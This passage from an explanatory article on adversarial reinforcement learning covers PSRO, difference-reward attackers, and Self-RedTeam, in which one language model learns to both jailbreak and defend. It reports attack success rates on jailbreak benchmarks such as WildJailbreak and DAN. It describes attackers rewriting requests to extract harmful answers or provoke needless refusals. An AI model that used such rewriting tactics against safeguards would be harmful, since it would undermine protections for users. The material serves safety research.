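1. It plays the stored policies against each other and records the average results in a table.
2. It treats the table as a small game and calculates how often each player should use each stored policy.
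3. It uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each player against the opponent's mixture. The opponent draws one stored policy at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed.
4. It adds the new policies to the collections.

The second step deals with the game between the two players, but it only has to solve a payoff table. The third step is a single-agent problem, although the learner doesn't know which opponent it has drawn and may need memory to identify it.

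Suppose PSRO is applied to rock-paper-scissors and both players' collections start with only rock. The best response is paper. In the game with only rock and paper, both players should always choose paper, so the next best response is scissors. The collections now contain all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no new policy can improve on that, so PSRO stops after two rounds. Alternating best responses never stop, because they keep only the latest move and have dropped rock by the time they reach scissors.

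Two older methods are special cases of PSRO. It becomes alternating best response if the second step puts all its weight on the opponent's latest policy, and fictitious play if that step weights all earlier policies equally.

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much learners overfit to their training partners. Two players in a small maze scored points by tagging each other with a light beam. The researchers trained several pairs separately and then swapped partners between pairs. On the simplest map, players that had learned at the same time, each treating the other as part of the environment, lost 34.2% of their combined reward after the swap. Players trained with a parallel version of PSRO lost 5.5%. On the hardest map, the losses were 71.7% and 15.0%. The combined reward measures how well two players score together, so it does not show how well either would resist an attack.

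In Leduc poker, exploitability fell faster at first with PSRO than with a neural-network version of fictitious play, but fictitious play ended with lower exploitability. PSRO's policies won more from weak opponents than the fictitious-play policies did.

The main drawback of PSRO is the amount of computation it needs. Every new policy requires its own reinforcement-learning run, and the table grows quickly. With ten policies each, two players have 100 combinations to play and three players have 1,000. In the worst case, the method has to find every possible strategy before it stops. Researchers are still trying to reduce this computation. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to train the responses with less experience, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to avoid simulating the games between stored policies.

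### When winning and harming the victim come apart

Many games are not zero-sum, for instance because both players lose points for a draw or earn extra points for natural movement. Suppose an attacking driver has three options:

| Attacker's option | Attacker's return | Victim's return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to its own destination | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Block the victim on the way | 2 | 0 | 2 |
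| Ram the victim | −5 | −4 | −1 |

An attacker that maximises its own return ignores the victim, and one that only minimises the victim's return rams it. Guo and colleagues train their attacker to maximise the difference between the two returns,

$$V^\alpha(s) - V^\nu(s),$$

which here favours blocking. They tested this attacker in four simulated robot games and StarCraft II and report higher win rates overall than with the earlier attack by Gleave and colleagues. In video games, they argue, an attacker can realistically know the victim's reward, because it depends on visible events such as losing units.

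A game that isn't zero-sum does not by itself require a two-agent formulation. When the victim is frozen, the attacker's return minus the victim's return is the attacker's return under the reward $R_\alpha - R_\nu$, so a single agent can be trained to maximize it.

If both sides learn, however, the max-min solution and the equilibrium can differ. A max-min driver prepares for an opponent that will ram it regardless of the harm to itself, so it may drive far too cautiously among people who just want to get home. Preparing for an opponent with its own goals requires finding an equilibrium of the game with both sides' actual payoffs, which is harder. Lanctot and colleagues note that an equilibrium of a zero-sum payoff table can be computed in polynomial time, but no comparably fast method is known for other tables. Fictitious play isn't guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium in these games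 either. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which even the players' average strategies keep cycling.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) predicts that victims trained in zero-sum games will be harder to exploit, because victims trained in games where both players can gain may have learned to cooperate in ways that an attacker can abuse.

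### Language models that train in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model as both attacker and defender. In its method, Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a request and the defender answers the new version. Half of the original requests are harmful, and half are harmless but resemble harmful ones. A judge model then scores the exchange. The attacker wins if it gets a harmful answer or makes the defender refuse a harmless request, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything. Each role can reason in private before it writes.

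Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a refusal scores 0 and a harmful answer scores less. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score at the equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt led to a harmful answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average below 0, which would contradict the equilibrium. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Training also adds separate rewards for correct formatting and for keeping the meaning of the original request, so the game is not exactly zero-sum.

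The researchers compared joint training with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions also included some training on ordinary conversations. These are the rates at which disguised harmful requests succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model:

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
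| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Joint training did better on three of the four benchmarks. Without the conversation training, it took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks because it had to generate new prompts, and it produced 50% more training examples, which may explain part of the gain. Liu and colleagues did not compare joint training with long alternating phases, in which a new attacker trains against each frozen defender, so the results don't show that simultaneous learning is better than taking turns.

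The jointly trained model is still far from the theoretical guarantee. X-Teaming, an automated attack that adapts over several messages, succeeded against that model 66% of the time, compared with 76% against the original.

Joint training also helped the attackers by making their tactics more varied. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the jointly trained attacker used no single tactic in more than 30%. When the defender is also learning, a repeated attack soon stops working, which gives the attacker an incentive to find others.

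Liu and colleagues name AdvGame and WaltzRL, both from 2025, as concurrent systems for joint safety training. They also cite a method that trains a population of attackers to defend against prompt injection.

### Which formulation fits which situation

The choice depends on what the other side does during training and what the developer wants to find out:

| Situation | Suitable formulation |
|---|---|
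| Looking for failures in a finished victim | Single-agent: train an attacker against the frozen victim |
| The victim has a memory but its parameters don't change | Single-agent: give the attacker a memory as well |
| The victim learns by a known rule that is small enough to track | Single-agent: include the victim's learning state in the attacker's state |
| The victim is a large network that keeps learning during the attack | Two-agent: a Markov game with two learners |
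| The victim is frozen but the game is not zero-sum | Single-agent: reward the attacker for the victim's losses as well as its own gains |
| Repairing one known weakness | Single-agent in turns: retrain against the frozen attacker, then train a new attacker |
| The victim has to withstand every permitted attacker | Two-agent: a max-min objective, with a changing attacker or a population |
| Every fixed strategy has a counter, as in rock-paper-scissors | Both: store old policies and train best responses to a mixture of them, as in PSRO |
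| Both sides learn and have goals of their own | Two-agent: look for an equilibrium of the actual game |
| Testing a victim that was trained jointly | Single-agent: freeze it and train new attackers against it |
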